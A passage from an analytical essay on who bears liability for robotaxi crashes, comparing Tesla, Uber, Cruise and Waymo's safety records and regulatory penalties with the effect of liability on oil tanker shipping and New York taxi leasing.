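The signal can also be wrong. A start-up with no money risks little by promising to pay, and an overconfident company will make the promise as readily as a safe one. Miller acknowledges that Cruise accepted fault and still failed, but he mainly blames its lack of candor with regulators. A seller might also refuse liability for reasons unrelated to the quality of its software, such as having no control over whether customers replace worn tyres.

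### Tesla as a seller and an operator

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving and also runs robotaxis. The two businesses share the company's wealth, management and basic technology, so if Tesla is more careful with the cars it operates, those factors cannot be the reason.

Tesla is much more careful about where its robotaxis go. According to Lambert, the robotaxis, unlike customers' cars, stay inside zones that mostly cover small parts of each city, keep to low-speed routes, largely avoid highways and skip the harder parts of town. When Tesla mapped the Miami zone, it consisted mostly of West Miami and a strip toward two neighboring cities. Tesla also used to stop its Cybercab service in Austin at 11 p.m., though *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) says that its robotaxis now run day and night in every city.

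Tesla removed human supervisors in stages. It launched the Austin service in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the passenger seat and began running cars without one around the end of the year. It started unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April 2026, then in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. Remote staff can speak to passengers after a crash and drive a stranded car by remote control, which Tesla does not offer to private car owners.

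The service also grew more slowly than Tesla had promised. Elon Musk had predicted that it would reach half the US population by the end of 2025, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. On the July 2026 call, he explained Tesla's caution by saying that "if we injure even one person, it'll be worldwide headline news" and that regulators would then "immediately clamp down". He contrasted that attention with the tens of thousands of Americans who die on the roads each year, mostly without press coverage.

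Musk's explanation is direct evidence that operating can change a company's incentives. He described losing reputation and permission to operate, the R in the formula for what a developer expects to pay, but did not mention damages. However, he was explaining a slow rollout to investors, and a company whose software was not ready would have expanded just as slowly. The rollout soon sped up. The robotaxis had driven a million unsupervised miles by early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*) and nearly two million by the end of that month. For one week in October they drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's cars did, though Waymo was still driving seven times as far nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

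Tesla did not change the basic technology for its robotaxis. They rely on cameras, like its customers' cars, and Elluswamy said they run early builds of the next version of Full Self-Driving, which will also work in private Model Ys. If Tesla thought lidar would prevent enough crashes to pay for itself, it could have added it to its small robotaxi fleet. Its managers may sincerely believe that cameras are enough. They may also worry that a robotaxi with extra sensors would suggest to millions of customers that their own cars will never drive themselves, in which case Tesla's interests as a seller would be limiting what it does as an operator.

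Shared software also makes the comparison less informative. If fear of a robotaxi crash leads Tesla to fix a fault, its customers eventually get the fix too. The two groups of cars could then have similar records even though operating robotaxis had made Tesla invest more in safety.

A more serious problem is that Tesla's two businesses differ both in who is responsible for a crash and in whether anyone supervises the software. Any sensible company would keep an unsupervised car away from difficult roads, whoever had to pay for a crash. The Bay Area service could help, because Tesla runs it but a human supervises every ride. If the safety drivers are Tesla's employees, the company is vicariously liable for their carelessness, whereas it can blame a careless customer. Comparing crash rates for these cars and customers' cars on the same streets would come closer to isolating the effect of responsibility,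 though a paid driver with a manager may watch the road better than an owner does.

### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

By mid-March 2026, Tesla had reported 15 robotaxi crashes to the federal government, in roughly 800,000 paid miles, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes. That is about one crash every 53,000 miles, though the newsletter gives the figure as 57,000. Tesla estimates that human drivers have a minor collision every 229,000 miles. On these figures, its robotaxis crashed more than four times as often as human drivers.

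The mileage is a weak basis for a crash rate. Paid miles leave out the distance cars drive empty on the way to a passenger. If Tesla's cars drove one empty mile for every two paid ones, the true rate would be one crash every 80,000 miles. The total may also include miles from the Bay Area, which Tesla counts among its robotaxi markets, although crashes with driver assistance belong in a separate category of federal reports. Including those miles would make the crash rate look too low.

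The human benchmark is no better, because robotaxi companies have to report incidents that few drivers would call a collision. Loynds lists contact with an SUV at 0.4 miles per hour and a car hitting a pothole at 5 miles per hour. Even an incident reported as causing an injury may be fairly mild. Tesla used to redact its crash descriptions, but some recent ones are public. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* quotes one from September, in which a car in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour and a passenger later said they had sought medical care.

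The latest count, from the newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), is 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal data between July 2025 and September 2026. Of these, 19 happened with a safety monitor in the car and 24 without. The driverless cars crashed about once every 83,000 miles.

The driverless cars' crash rate seems to have improved, although the numbers are small and late reports could add to September's total. The cars had 18 crashes in roughly their first million miles, or one every 56,000 miles, and six in nearly a million miles during September, or about one every 160,000. Motorhead argues that safety is getting worse, because crashes rose from three a month in early summer to nine in August and six in September, but the cars were also driving much farther.

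Nobody can tell from these counts whether the robotaxis are safer than human drivers. The IIHS researchers found that 22% of robotaxi crashes in general were serious enough to report to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla's 24 driverless crashes, Tesla would have had about 2.6 such crashes per million miles, twice Waymo's rate but well below the human rate of 4.06. If the share were half, Tesla's rate would be about six per million, higher than the human rate. The true share may well be higher than 22%, because NHTSA has since stopped requiring reports of the most trivial incidents.

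Operating has also led to a new kind of crash for Tesla. In five of the 43 cases, a remote employee was driving, usually after the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no similar case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Remote staff are one of an operator's main advantages over a seller, but steering a car through a video link is difficult. Waymo's remote assistants normally only advise the software.

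### When customers own driverless cars

Two plans could separate the explanations better than any existing data. Tesla's plan to add customers' cars to its robotaxi network would change who owns the cars but not who operates them. Waymo and Toyota are considering privately owned cars that use Waymo's technology, which could change both. Each explanation for operators' safety predicts different results:

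| Main cause of operators' safety | Customers' cars in Tesla's network | Waymo's system in private cars |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for crashes | As safe as Tesla's own robotaxis if Tesla pays for their crashes | Less investment in safety if owners bear part of the cost |
| Remote staff and data | No change | More crashes if Waymo monitors and helps less |
| Sensors and maps | No change | No change unless private cars get cheaper sensors |
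| Limited service areas | No change inside Tesla's zones | More crashes if owners can drive in harder places |
| New, well-kept cars | More crashes as the cars age | More crashes as the cars age |
| Permits and reporting | No change if the same rules apply | More crashes if private cars face weaker rules |
| Wealth, or a developer that was already careful | No change | No change |

Tesla's plan would mainly test whether maintenance matters, since the same company would operate the same technology in the same zones. If Tesla made owners' insurance pay for crashes, it would operate the cars without bearing the full cost of harm. If it then took less care with the cars, that would be evidence that paying for harm makes operators more careful.

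*Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that Tesla is aiming to start in the second quarter of 2027 but has not explained the insurance or how much owners will earn. The owners may not be typical motorists. *To Own or Not to Own* (Li and Zardini, 2026) models a market in which private owners decide when to offer their driverless cars for rides and a platform matches them with passengers. Some people in the model buy a car only to rent it out. Such cars would cover far more miles than a family car and wear out sooner, so it would matter more how well their owners maintained them.

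Waymo's plan would be a better test of liability, especially if some states made the company pay for every crash while others let it share the cost with owners. The software and sensors could be identical in both groups, so a difference in how quickly Waymo fixed faults would be hard to explain by anything other than liability. But Waymo would probably send the same update to every car, which would eliminate the difference.

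Private buyers will have to wait in any case. In October 2026, Toyota (2026) said only that the two companies would "continue to explore" the technology for personally owned vehicles, and gave no product or date. Their definite plans are for another ride-hailing fleet. Toyota will build the cars with Waymo's equipment at a factory in Japan, and the companies will begin testing them there in 2027.

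## Why have some fleet operators failed on safety?

Uber, Cruise and Waymo have all run self-driving cars themselves, with no customer driving who could share the blame, and all three have had serious safety failures. Comparing what each company paid afterwards with what made it change helps show which costs affect an operator's behavior.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car. Uber operated the car, wrote its software, decided where it drove and employed Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver who should have been watching the road.

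The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reported on the crash in 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it never determined that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected the emergency, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any response so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up too late.

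Several of Uber's choices had made the car depend heavily on her. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash and found that its system would have prevented 17. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the staff in each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the safety drivers, but managers rarely checked the recordings, and the self-driving unit had no safety division. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture, and criticized Arizona's oversight.

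Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks for an undisclosed amount. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber was answerable in civil law for her carelessness because she worked for it, but she alone faced criminal charges. A company that operates its own cars can therefore still have a safety driver in the moral crumple zone.

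The settlement was probably small compared with what Uber hoped to gain. In April 2019, 13 months after the crash, Toyota, SoftBank and the parts maker Denso agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit, valuing it at $7.25 billion. Even a $50 million settlement would have been less than 1% of that valuation. A manager who expected to pay damages and face no other penalty would have had little reason to slow the program down.

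Losing permission to test had a more visible effect. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Uber stopped its tests everywhere and closed its Arizona operation in May. When it returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, it put two employees in each car, drove only in daylight and at low speeds, and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. It had also removed the one-second delay. Uber could have made most of these changes before Herzberg died, since none required a breakthrough. But its engineers had also learned a good deal from the crash itself, so the suspension was not the only reason for the changes. In December 2020, Uber transferred its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, and invested $400 million in that company.

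### Cruise in San Francisco

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The driver fled. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

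A human driver had started the crash, but Cruise's car made it much worse. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) discusses the case without naming the company. Koopman and Widen think the robotaxi could arguably have avoided even the first impact by driving more defensively. They also reject the company's attempt to present the dragging as an unforeseeable freak event, because a car that has just hit someone should locate that person before it moves.

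Cruise met regulators the next day. More than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, according to a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate, but nobody from Cruise mentioned it in the meetings. Its representatives played a video and expected officials to see the dragging for themselves. The law firm found that a bad internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of the video clearly. Cruise also showed journalists a clip that ended before the car began to drag the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned about the dragging from another government agency.

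On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a human driver. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented how safe they were. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. It recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other senior people and about a quarter of its staff. General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

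The direct payments were modest:

| Payment by Cruise | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement with the injured pedestrian | $8m to $12m, as reported |
| California Public Utilities Commission, for withholding information | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, for incomplete crash reports | $1.5m |
| US Justice Department, for a false report | $0.5m |
| Total | about $10m to $14m |

General Motors' operating losses on Cruise, by contrast, exceeded $10 billion. Changing Lanes calls the settlement and the state fine "trivial sums". Spread evenly over eight years, those losses come to about $3.4 million a day, so the amounts in the table add up to roughly four days of losses.

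Most of the $10 billion, however, was the ordinary cost of developing robotaxis, which General Motors had spent before October 2023, so the total overstates what the crash cost. The cost of the delay is a better measure. Nearly fourteen months passed between the suspension and General Motors' decision to leave. At Cruise's average rate of loss, a delay of that length costs about $1.4 billion, at least 100 times the direct payments. This figure is rough because Cruise cut its spending after the suspension and continued some useful work.

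General Motors might have given up on Cruise even without the delay. It cited the time and money it would take to expand, as well as growing competition, as its reasons for leaving. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their own self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable scandal. But the suspension did far more damage to Cruise than the settlement did. It stopped Cruise from earning fares or gaining driverless experience in its main market while Waymo continued to do both.

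### Why the threat did not prevent the crash

Cruise seems to have paid for most of the harm to the pedestrian, although someone else had hit her first. Its internalized share for that crash was probably high even without counting the lost permits. Cruise also had a warning before that crash. In August 2023, a week after the state allowed it to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, one of its taxis collided with a fire engine answering an emergency call. Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

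Expected growth can outweigh even a very large penalty. General Motors had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. Suppose a company would gain $500 million by launching a year early, but launching before the software is ready adds a 10% chance of a disaster that costs it $2 billion. The expected penalty is $200 million, so the company launches. It would wait only if it thought the chance of disaster was above 25%, and managers who believe in their product tend to underestimate that chance. People on the street bear the physical risk and receive none of the $500 million.

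Many of the problems that robotaxis caused before the crash also cost their operators almost nothing. Koopman and Widen cite 74 occasions on which San Francisco's fire department said that robotaxis had interfered with its work. Nobody could show definitively that this interference had injured anyone, so nobody could claim damages, and a company that judged its safety by its legal bills would have seen no reason to worry.

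### Waymo and school buses

Waymo has a much better crash record than Cruise had, and its failures so far are different. Several involve dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for these buses but then driving on too early. Waymo explained why in its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, and the software in some cars then determined that the car was obstructing a school bus and should move.

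Because Waymo owned every car it operated, it could correct the software without having to notify or persuade customers. Its monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, and its engineers identified the cause in October. By November 17, eight weeks after the first case, it had corrected the software in all 3,067 cars. It did not decide to call the correction a recall until December 2.

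But the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. The correction in November could not have prevented that mistake, because a person made it. It might have been safer for the car to wait.

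Waymo could have taken a simpler precaution. Austin's school district had counted 19 violations and asked the company to stay off the roads when children were traveling to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to. The January violation happened at 7:55 on a Monday morning, so Waymo's cars were evidently still driving at those times. Stopping would have cost Waymo fares during busy hours, and the penalties for continuing were very small. The 12 citations it knew of that related to the original fault would total $15,000 at $1,250 each, the most that Texas law sets for a first offense.

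Human drivers also behave badly around school buses. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin that morning, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often people do this before it decided on a recall. Waymo could reasonably argue that its cars were no worse than the traffic around them. But as Koopman and Widen explain, NHTSA looks for a specific behavior or design fault that it can connect to a pattern of harmful incidents, and it has not traditionally weighed this against a vehicle's overall effect on safety. A company can therefore have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still face a recall over one such fault.

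On November 9, 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the violations happened after Waymo had finished updating its fleet. NHTSA will also try to find out what caused the violations after the update.

### Waymo on freeways

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction followed a similar pattern, except that a state regulator eventually intervened. In April 2026, its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had either failed to recognize the construction zones or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

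Waymo restricted its freeway driving the day after the May incidents, before any recall. It then changed the software to better recognize construction zones and slow down near them, and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. It began returning to freeways on June 25. It had acted even faster in April, when an empty car encountered a flooded road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* records that Waymo changed its operations the same day, April 20.

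The new software did not solve the construction problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. This time Waymo kept carrying passengers on freeways. Its managers may have thought the remaining cases were minor or that a solution was close. None of the incidents caused a collision or an injury, so none led to damages that might have changed their minds.

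Two incidents in particular drew the DMV's attention. On November 5, three Waymos entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

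Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every state, although the DMV has authority only in California. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, points out that this was the company's second national pause of the year. Waymo also issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One was for a fault Waymo had already corrected, in which cars did not stay stopped when police officers signaled to them by hand. The other was for the closed lanes. Waymo still had no final remedy for that fault by November 30, so it was keeping the cars off freeways.

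The sequence suggests that the permit influenced Waymo more than liability did. Waymo had promised to pay for any crash, but it continued through at least eight incidents in five weeks and stopped nationally only after the ban. The restrictions it imposed in April and May without an order from the DMV are evidence against this, though it may have imposed them partly to avoid such an order.

### What a permit is worth

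California could have done much more damage to Waymo. The state accounts for roughly two-thirds of the company's rides, based on the 51,000 a day there in September and the national total of just over half a million a week that Sataua reports. At an assumed $20 a ride, losing all of California would cost Waymo about $1 million a day in fares. The freeway ban costs it part of that, because its taxis still carry passengers on ordinary streets and can make many of the same trips more slowly.

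A limited ban is easier to justify than the complete suspension that Cruise received. If regulators can only permit everything or forbid everything, they may hesitate to act against a company whose cars prevent many injuries overall, and the company may reasonably expect them to hesitate. California will lift its restriction on Waymo when the company shows that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Waymo therefore loses money every day until it solves the problem, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Damages cannot work this way because a court can award them only after an injury.

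The DMV can now also apply this pressure in more ways. Under rules that California adopted in 2026, local officials can order robotaxis to leave or avoid the area around an emergency. Sierra Daily News reports that the DMV may restrict or suspend a company's permits if its cars ignore such an order.

Permits are still a crude way to prevent harm. Regulators tend to react to visible incidents, such as a viral video of a car dodging the police, and may miss less dramatic faults that cause more harm. A freeway ban could even cause some injuries by sending cars onto city streets, where crashes are usually more frequent per mile. Nobody has published an estimate of whether such a ban prevents more harm than it causes.

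The stakes will also rise as Waymo grows. Claims Journal links to reports that the company plans to increase its fleet about fivefold, to 20,000 cars. The present fleet had 11 incidents of cars entering closed lanes in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. At the same rate per car, the larger fleet would have about 49 in the same length of time. With more cars, Waymo would lose more in a suspension, but it would also lose more by slowing down to fix a fault. Because all the cars run similar software, one bad release can affect the whole fleet at once. The school bus fault, for example, arrived with a single release. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that constant software changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that older versions drove.

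### Who holds the evidence?

An operator can lose its permit only if regulators find out what its cars did, and much of the evidence is on the operator's own computers. Cruise had the clearest record of its car dragging the pedestrian, and for a time the DMV did not know about it.

Suppose a company's car injures someone and the crash reveals a serious fault. If the company reports everything, it expects a short suspension that costs $200 million. If it hides the worst part and the regulator finds out, it loses $2 billion. Hiding it has the lower expected cost when the chance of discovery is below 10%. If the penalty for hiding it were only $400 million, that threshold would rise to 50%. This is a reason to punish concealment much more severely than the crash, and it makes California's treatment of Cruise easier to defend.

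It also complicates the lesson other companies will take from the case. If Cruise failed because it was not candid, as Changing Lanes argues, the easiest way for a competitor to avoid the same fate is to be honest with regulators, which may not involve building a safer car. Honesty does improve safety indirectly, because regulators who know about a fault can insist that the company fix it.

Waymo has been more open, and much of what the public knows about its construction-zone incidents comes from its own recall filings. But Waymo also has less opportunity to hide things. Austin's school buses carry cameras that photograph passing cars, which helped the district count violations itself, and another driver filmed the encounter with the highway patrol. It is hard to say how much of Waymo's candor comes from principle and how much from the likelihood that somebody else has a recording.

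Outside cameras and witnesses can establish only part of what happened. The bus's cameras could show that a Waymo had passed it on January 12, but not that an employee in Michigan had told the car to go. No witness in Tempe could have known that Uber's software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the car hit her. Investigators needed the companies' own records to learn these facts, which determine whether the remedy should be new software, better training for remote staff or a second person in the car.

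## What do oil tankers, taxis and nuclear plants show?

Only a few companies have run driverless cars, and none for long. Businesses in older industries have faced a similar choice between doing dangerous work themselves and leaving it to someone else, and some of their records go back decades.

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. A jury awarded local fishermen $287 million in compensation and $5 billion in punitive damages, though a court later threw out the $5 billion as excessive. In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which raised the lowest federal cap on a tanker owner's liability from $250,000 to $10 million and let states impose more liability. Twenty of the 23 coastal states set no limit on companies' liability.

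Shipowners and politicians predicted that large oil companies would respond by giving up their tankers. Small companies with old ships and few assets would carry the oil instead and go bankrupt after a large spill, creating a judgment-proof problem across the whole industry. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, argues that the oil companies did the opposite, and offers a model of why they might.

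### Why a company might keep dangerous work in-house

Suppose a job is worth $100 if it goes well. An accident makes it worth nothing and does $1,000 of damage. Low care costs $2 and leaves a 2% chance of an accident, while high care costs $10 and leaves a 1% chance. An oil company that does the job itself can pay the whole $1,000. With low care, it expects to receive $98, spend $2 on care and pay $20 in damages, which leaves $76. With high care, it expects to make $79, so it chooses high care.

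A contractor with only $500 can pay about half of the damages. The two companies together expect to make $86 if the contractor takes low care and $84 if it takes high care, so they will agree that it should do the job with low care and share the $7 they gain. But the victims now bear an expected $10 of uncompensated harm, so society is $3 worse off.

Now suppose there is a chance, q, that a court makes the oil company pay whatever the contractor cannot. The table shows the two companies' combined profit when the damage is $1,000 and when it is $2,000.

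| Who does the job | Damage | Profit with low care | Profit with high care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil company | $1,000 | $76 | $79 |
| Contractor with $500 | $1,000 | $86 − $10q | $84 − $5q |
| Oil company | $2,000 | $56 | $69 |
| Contractor with $500 | $2,000 | $86 − $30q | $84 − $15q |

When the damage is $1,000 and q is above 2/5, the oil company wants the contractor to take high care but cannot see how careful the contractor is. It can only pay a bonus for each job that ends without an accident. High care costs the contractor $8 more and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, so the contractor gains from it only if an accident would cost them at least $800. The contractor has only $500 to lose, so the bonus would have to be about $300, which is three times what the job is worth. The contractor will therefore take low care under any contract the oil company can afford.

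The oil company therefore compares $79 from doing the job itself with $86 − $10q from contracting it out. It stops contracting out once q passes 70%. If the damage doubles to $2,000, that threshold falls to 17/30, or about 57%. A company with a 60% chance of being liable would therefore hire the contractor when an accident does $1,000 of damage, but do the job itself when the damage is $2,000.

Brooks concludes that larger damages lead to less contracting out whenever q, the share of the contractor's accidents that courts make the oil company pay for, is above zero. His own example supports this only when q is above one half. In the example, the careless contractor has twice as many accidents as the oil company would have if it did the job carefully itself. When q is below one half, the oil company pays for fewer accidents by contracting out, and it saves more as the damage grows. With q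 at 30%, doubling the damage raises the gain from contracting out from $4 to $8. Higher liability can therefore push dangerous work into small companies or out of them, depending on how easily victims can make the large company behind the contractor pay.

Oil companies had reason to think that victims could hold them liable. The federal law did not make the owner of the oil liable for a spill from someone else's ship, but several states did. Florida, for example, could charge the oil's owner for cleanup costs that the ship's owner had not paid. A New York court held that even a broker who neither owned nor delivered the oil could be liable. An oil company's reputation could also suffer if the public learned that it owned the spilled oil.

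American courts may also hold a company liable for a contractor if it keeps control over the work. In one earlier case, a court found enough evidence of control to proceed against Standard Oil, largely because the company had given its contractor safety manuals. This rule gives companies a reason to supervise contractors less closely, since closer supervision makes them easier to sue. A company that does the work itself has no such reason to limit its supervision.

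### Did oil companies take back their shipping?

Brooks used US Army Corps of Engineers records to measure how much crude oil about 20 major oil companies carried by water between American ports. He also collected data on who owned the American tanker fleet.

| Year | Majors' share of domestic crude shipments | Majors' share of US tanker capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 27.9% | 31% |
| 1989 | 28.8% | 31% |
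| 1990 | 62.2% | 30% |
| 1991 | 64.4% | 31% |
| 1993 | 67.4% | 34% |
| 1996 | 66.7% | 42% |

The majors' share of shipments more than doubled in 1990 and stayed high. Brooks considers several explanations other than liability. Ships' share of domestic crude transport stayed close to 47% from 1989 to 1992, so companies had not switched between ships and pipelines. Britain had similar liability rules before 1990 and did not change them. The majors carried 12% more British domestic crude in 1990, compared with 114% more on American tankers, and the British increase disappeared the next year. The majors also began to carry more American gasoline and other fuels, but the change was smaller, as Brooks would expect, because gasoline evaporates and costs less to clean up.

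These comparisons make a worldwide change in oil shipping an unlikely explanation. But the jump is suspiciously fast. President Bush signed the Act on August 18, 1990, when 63% of the year had passed. If the majors had carried 28.8% of the oil until that day and all of it afterwards, their share for the year would have been about 55%, below the 62.2% in the data. If the figures are right, the majors must have begun carrying a larger share before the Act was signed. That is possible because Congress was already holding hearings on the bill in 1989, but their share barely rose that year.

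It is also hard to explain how the majors moved more than twice as much crude in 1990 as in 1989 when their share of tanker capacity did not grow until 1992. Even then, their share grew because independent owners' fleets shrank faster than the majors' did. Brooks suggests that a fleet takes time to change, which explains why the majors did not own more ships in 1990 but not how they carried so much more oil.

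Alaskan crude may help explain the jump. It made up about 65% of domestic shipments both before and after the Act, close to the majors' share from 1990 onwards. The National Research Council's *Domestic (Jones Act) Tanker Trade* (1998), part of a review for the US government, reports that Exxon, BP and ARCO, the three main producers in Alaska, each used its own fleet, including ships on long charters. Contractors ran some of BP's tankers. The Corps may have begun to record oil companies as the operators of ships they already controlled. Brooks found that the 20 largest operators of 1990 carried 76% of the crude that year and only 38% the year before, but a change in record-keeping would produce the same result. Nobody has shown that such a change happened, so the jump remains unexplained.

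Imports provide another test, because the Act also applied to foreign oil arriving in American ports. The National Research Council's *Economic Impact of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 on the International Tanker Fleet* reports that oil companies' share of the tankers carrying this oil fell from 23% in 1990 to 17% in 1994. Seven major companies had been reducing their fleets since 1973, and higher liability evidently did not reverse the trend. Another chapter of the Council's review, *Operational Makeup of the Maritime Oil Transportation Industry* (1998), compares 1990, which it treats as the last year before the Act, with 1994 and finds no change in trading patterns or ship sizes that was clearly due to the Act.

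Wood's *An Investigation of Liability and the Oil Tanker Market*, a later doctoral dissertation at George Washington University, avoids the problems with 1990 by using records of tankers' port calls to compare states. Tankers belonging to major oil companies were more likely than others to call at ports in states that extended liability to the owner of the oil. This supports the main idea of Brooks's model, that companies keep dangerous work in-house when they expect to pay for a contractor's accidents. But states also differ in their refineries and in which companies own them, so the result depends on how well the study adjusted for those differences.

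### Control without operation

Some oil companies gained more control over the tankers they hired without operating more ships themselves. Rowland and Trench (1992), in *Transporting U.S. Oil Imports*, interviewed oil companies, shipowners and insurers for the US Department of Energy, and compared the tankers that called at American ports in the third quarters of 1989 and 1991. The mix of owners had barely changed, but charterers were inspecting ships more strictly, working more closely with independent owners and hiring more ships on long contracts. The ships were also newer. Under the Act's schedule for retiring old tankers, 43% of the foreign tankers calling in 1991 would still be allowed to call after 2005, compared with 32% of those in 1989.

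ARCO reacted by promising to carry all its own oil in double-hulled tankers, each with $1.25 billion of insurance. Shell's international shipping arm stopped delivering crude to most American ports, but its American subsidiary continued to charter ships. Texaco removed its name from 31 tankers. Exxon moved its shipping into a subsidiary with a different name, though it denied that it was trying to avoid liability. A company can therefore keep operating ships while making it harder for victims to reach its other assets.

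The predicted takeover by careless operators did not happen. The amount of oil spilled by tankers and oil barges fell by nearly 80%, from an average of about 3.8 million gallons a year from 1980 to 1988 to about 0.8 million from 1991 to 1996, according to the figures in Brooks. But the annual number of spills had already fallen by almost half during the 1980s, and the Act changed much more than liability. It required double hulls on new tankers, began to phase out old ones and made companies plan for spills. The data cannot show how much of the improvement came from liability, let alone from oil companies operating their own ships.

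Brooks asks whether liability changes who operates, while the main question about self-driving cars is whether operating makes a company safer. His work gives some support to Logue's prediction that carmakers would keep more control of their cars if the law made them pay for every crash. The experience with imports suggests that they might do this through stricter contracts and more monitoring, without running taxis.

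### Hazards that take years to appear

Other industries reacted to liability as the shipowners had predicted for oil. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied the entry of small companies into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, focusing on dangers such as toxic materials that make workers ill many years later. They link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to a large rise in the number of small corporations in risky industries. According to Brooks, they estimate that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the whole economy by roughly 20%.

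The long delay probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a chemical company hires a small contractor to handle a dangerous solvent, and the contractor's workers develop cancer 20 years later. By then the contractor may have closed, and the workers may struggle to prove where they were exposed or who gave the orders, so the chemical company is unlikely to pay. In Brooks's example, higher damages make contracting out more attractive when the chance of paying is low. By contrast, an oil spill is visible within hours, and investigators can usually identify the ship and its cargo.

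The estimate of 20% is large for a single cause, and new technology or cheaper credit could also have helped small companies enter the industry in the same years. A comparison of companies that faced different liability rules at the same time would be more convincing. However, other researchers did observe companies handing over risky work. Large petrochemical companies commonly left contractors to train and supervise contract workers, even though the large companies were often better at it. If they had trained these workers themselves, they might have become liable for them.

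A car crash is more like an oil spill than a slow disease, because the victim knows at once that she has been hurt. But if the carmaker's part in the crash is hard to prove, the carmaker is in some ways closer to the chemical company than to Exxon.

### New York taxis

New York's taxis are a closer test of the main question, because some drivers own their cars and others lease them. Many owners drive for one twelve-hour shift and lease the same car to another driver for the other.

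*Do Social Connections Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Jackson and Schneider, 2010) reports that a taxi's owner paid for insurance, at $7,000 to $13,000 a year, and for all repairs, at $4,000 to $10,000. The lessee paid a flat fee, fuel, tolls and many of his own fines, and kept every fare. The owner could take a deposit against accidents that were the lessee's fault, but the city limited it to $500. A lessee who destroyed a new car, which cost about $28,000, might therefore lose less than 2% of its price.

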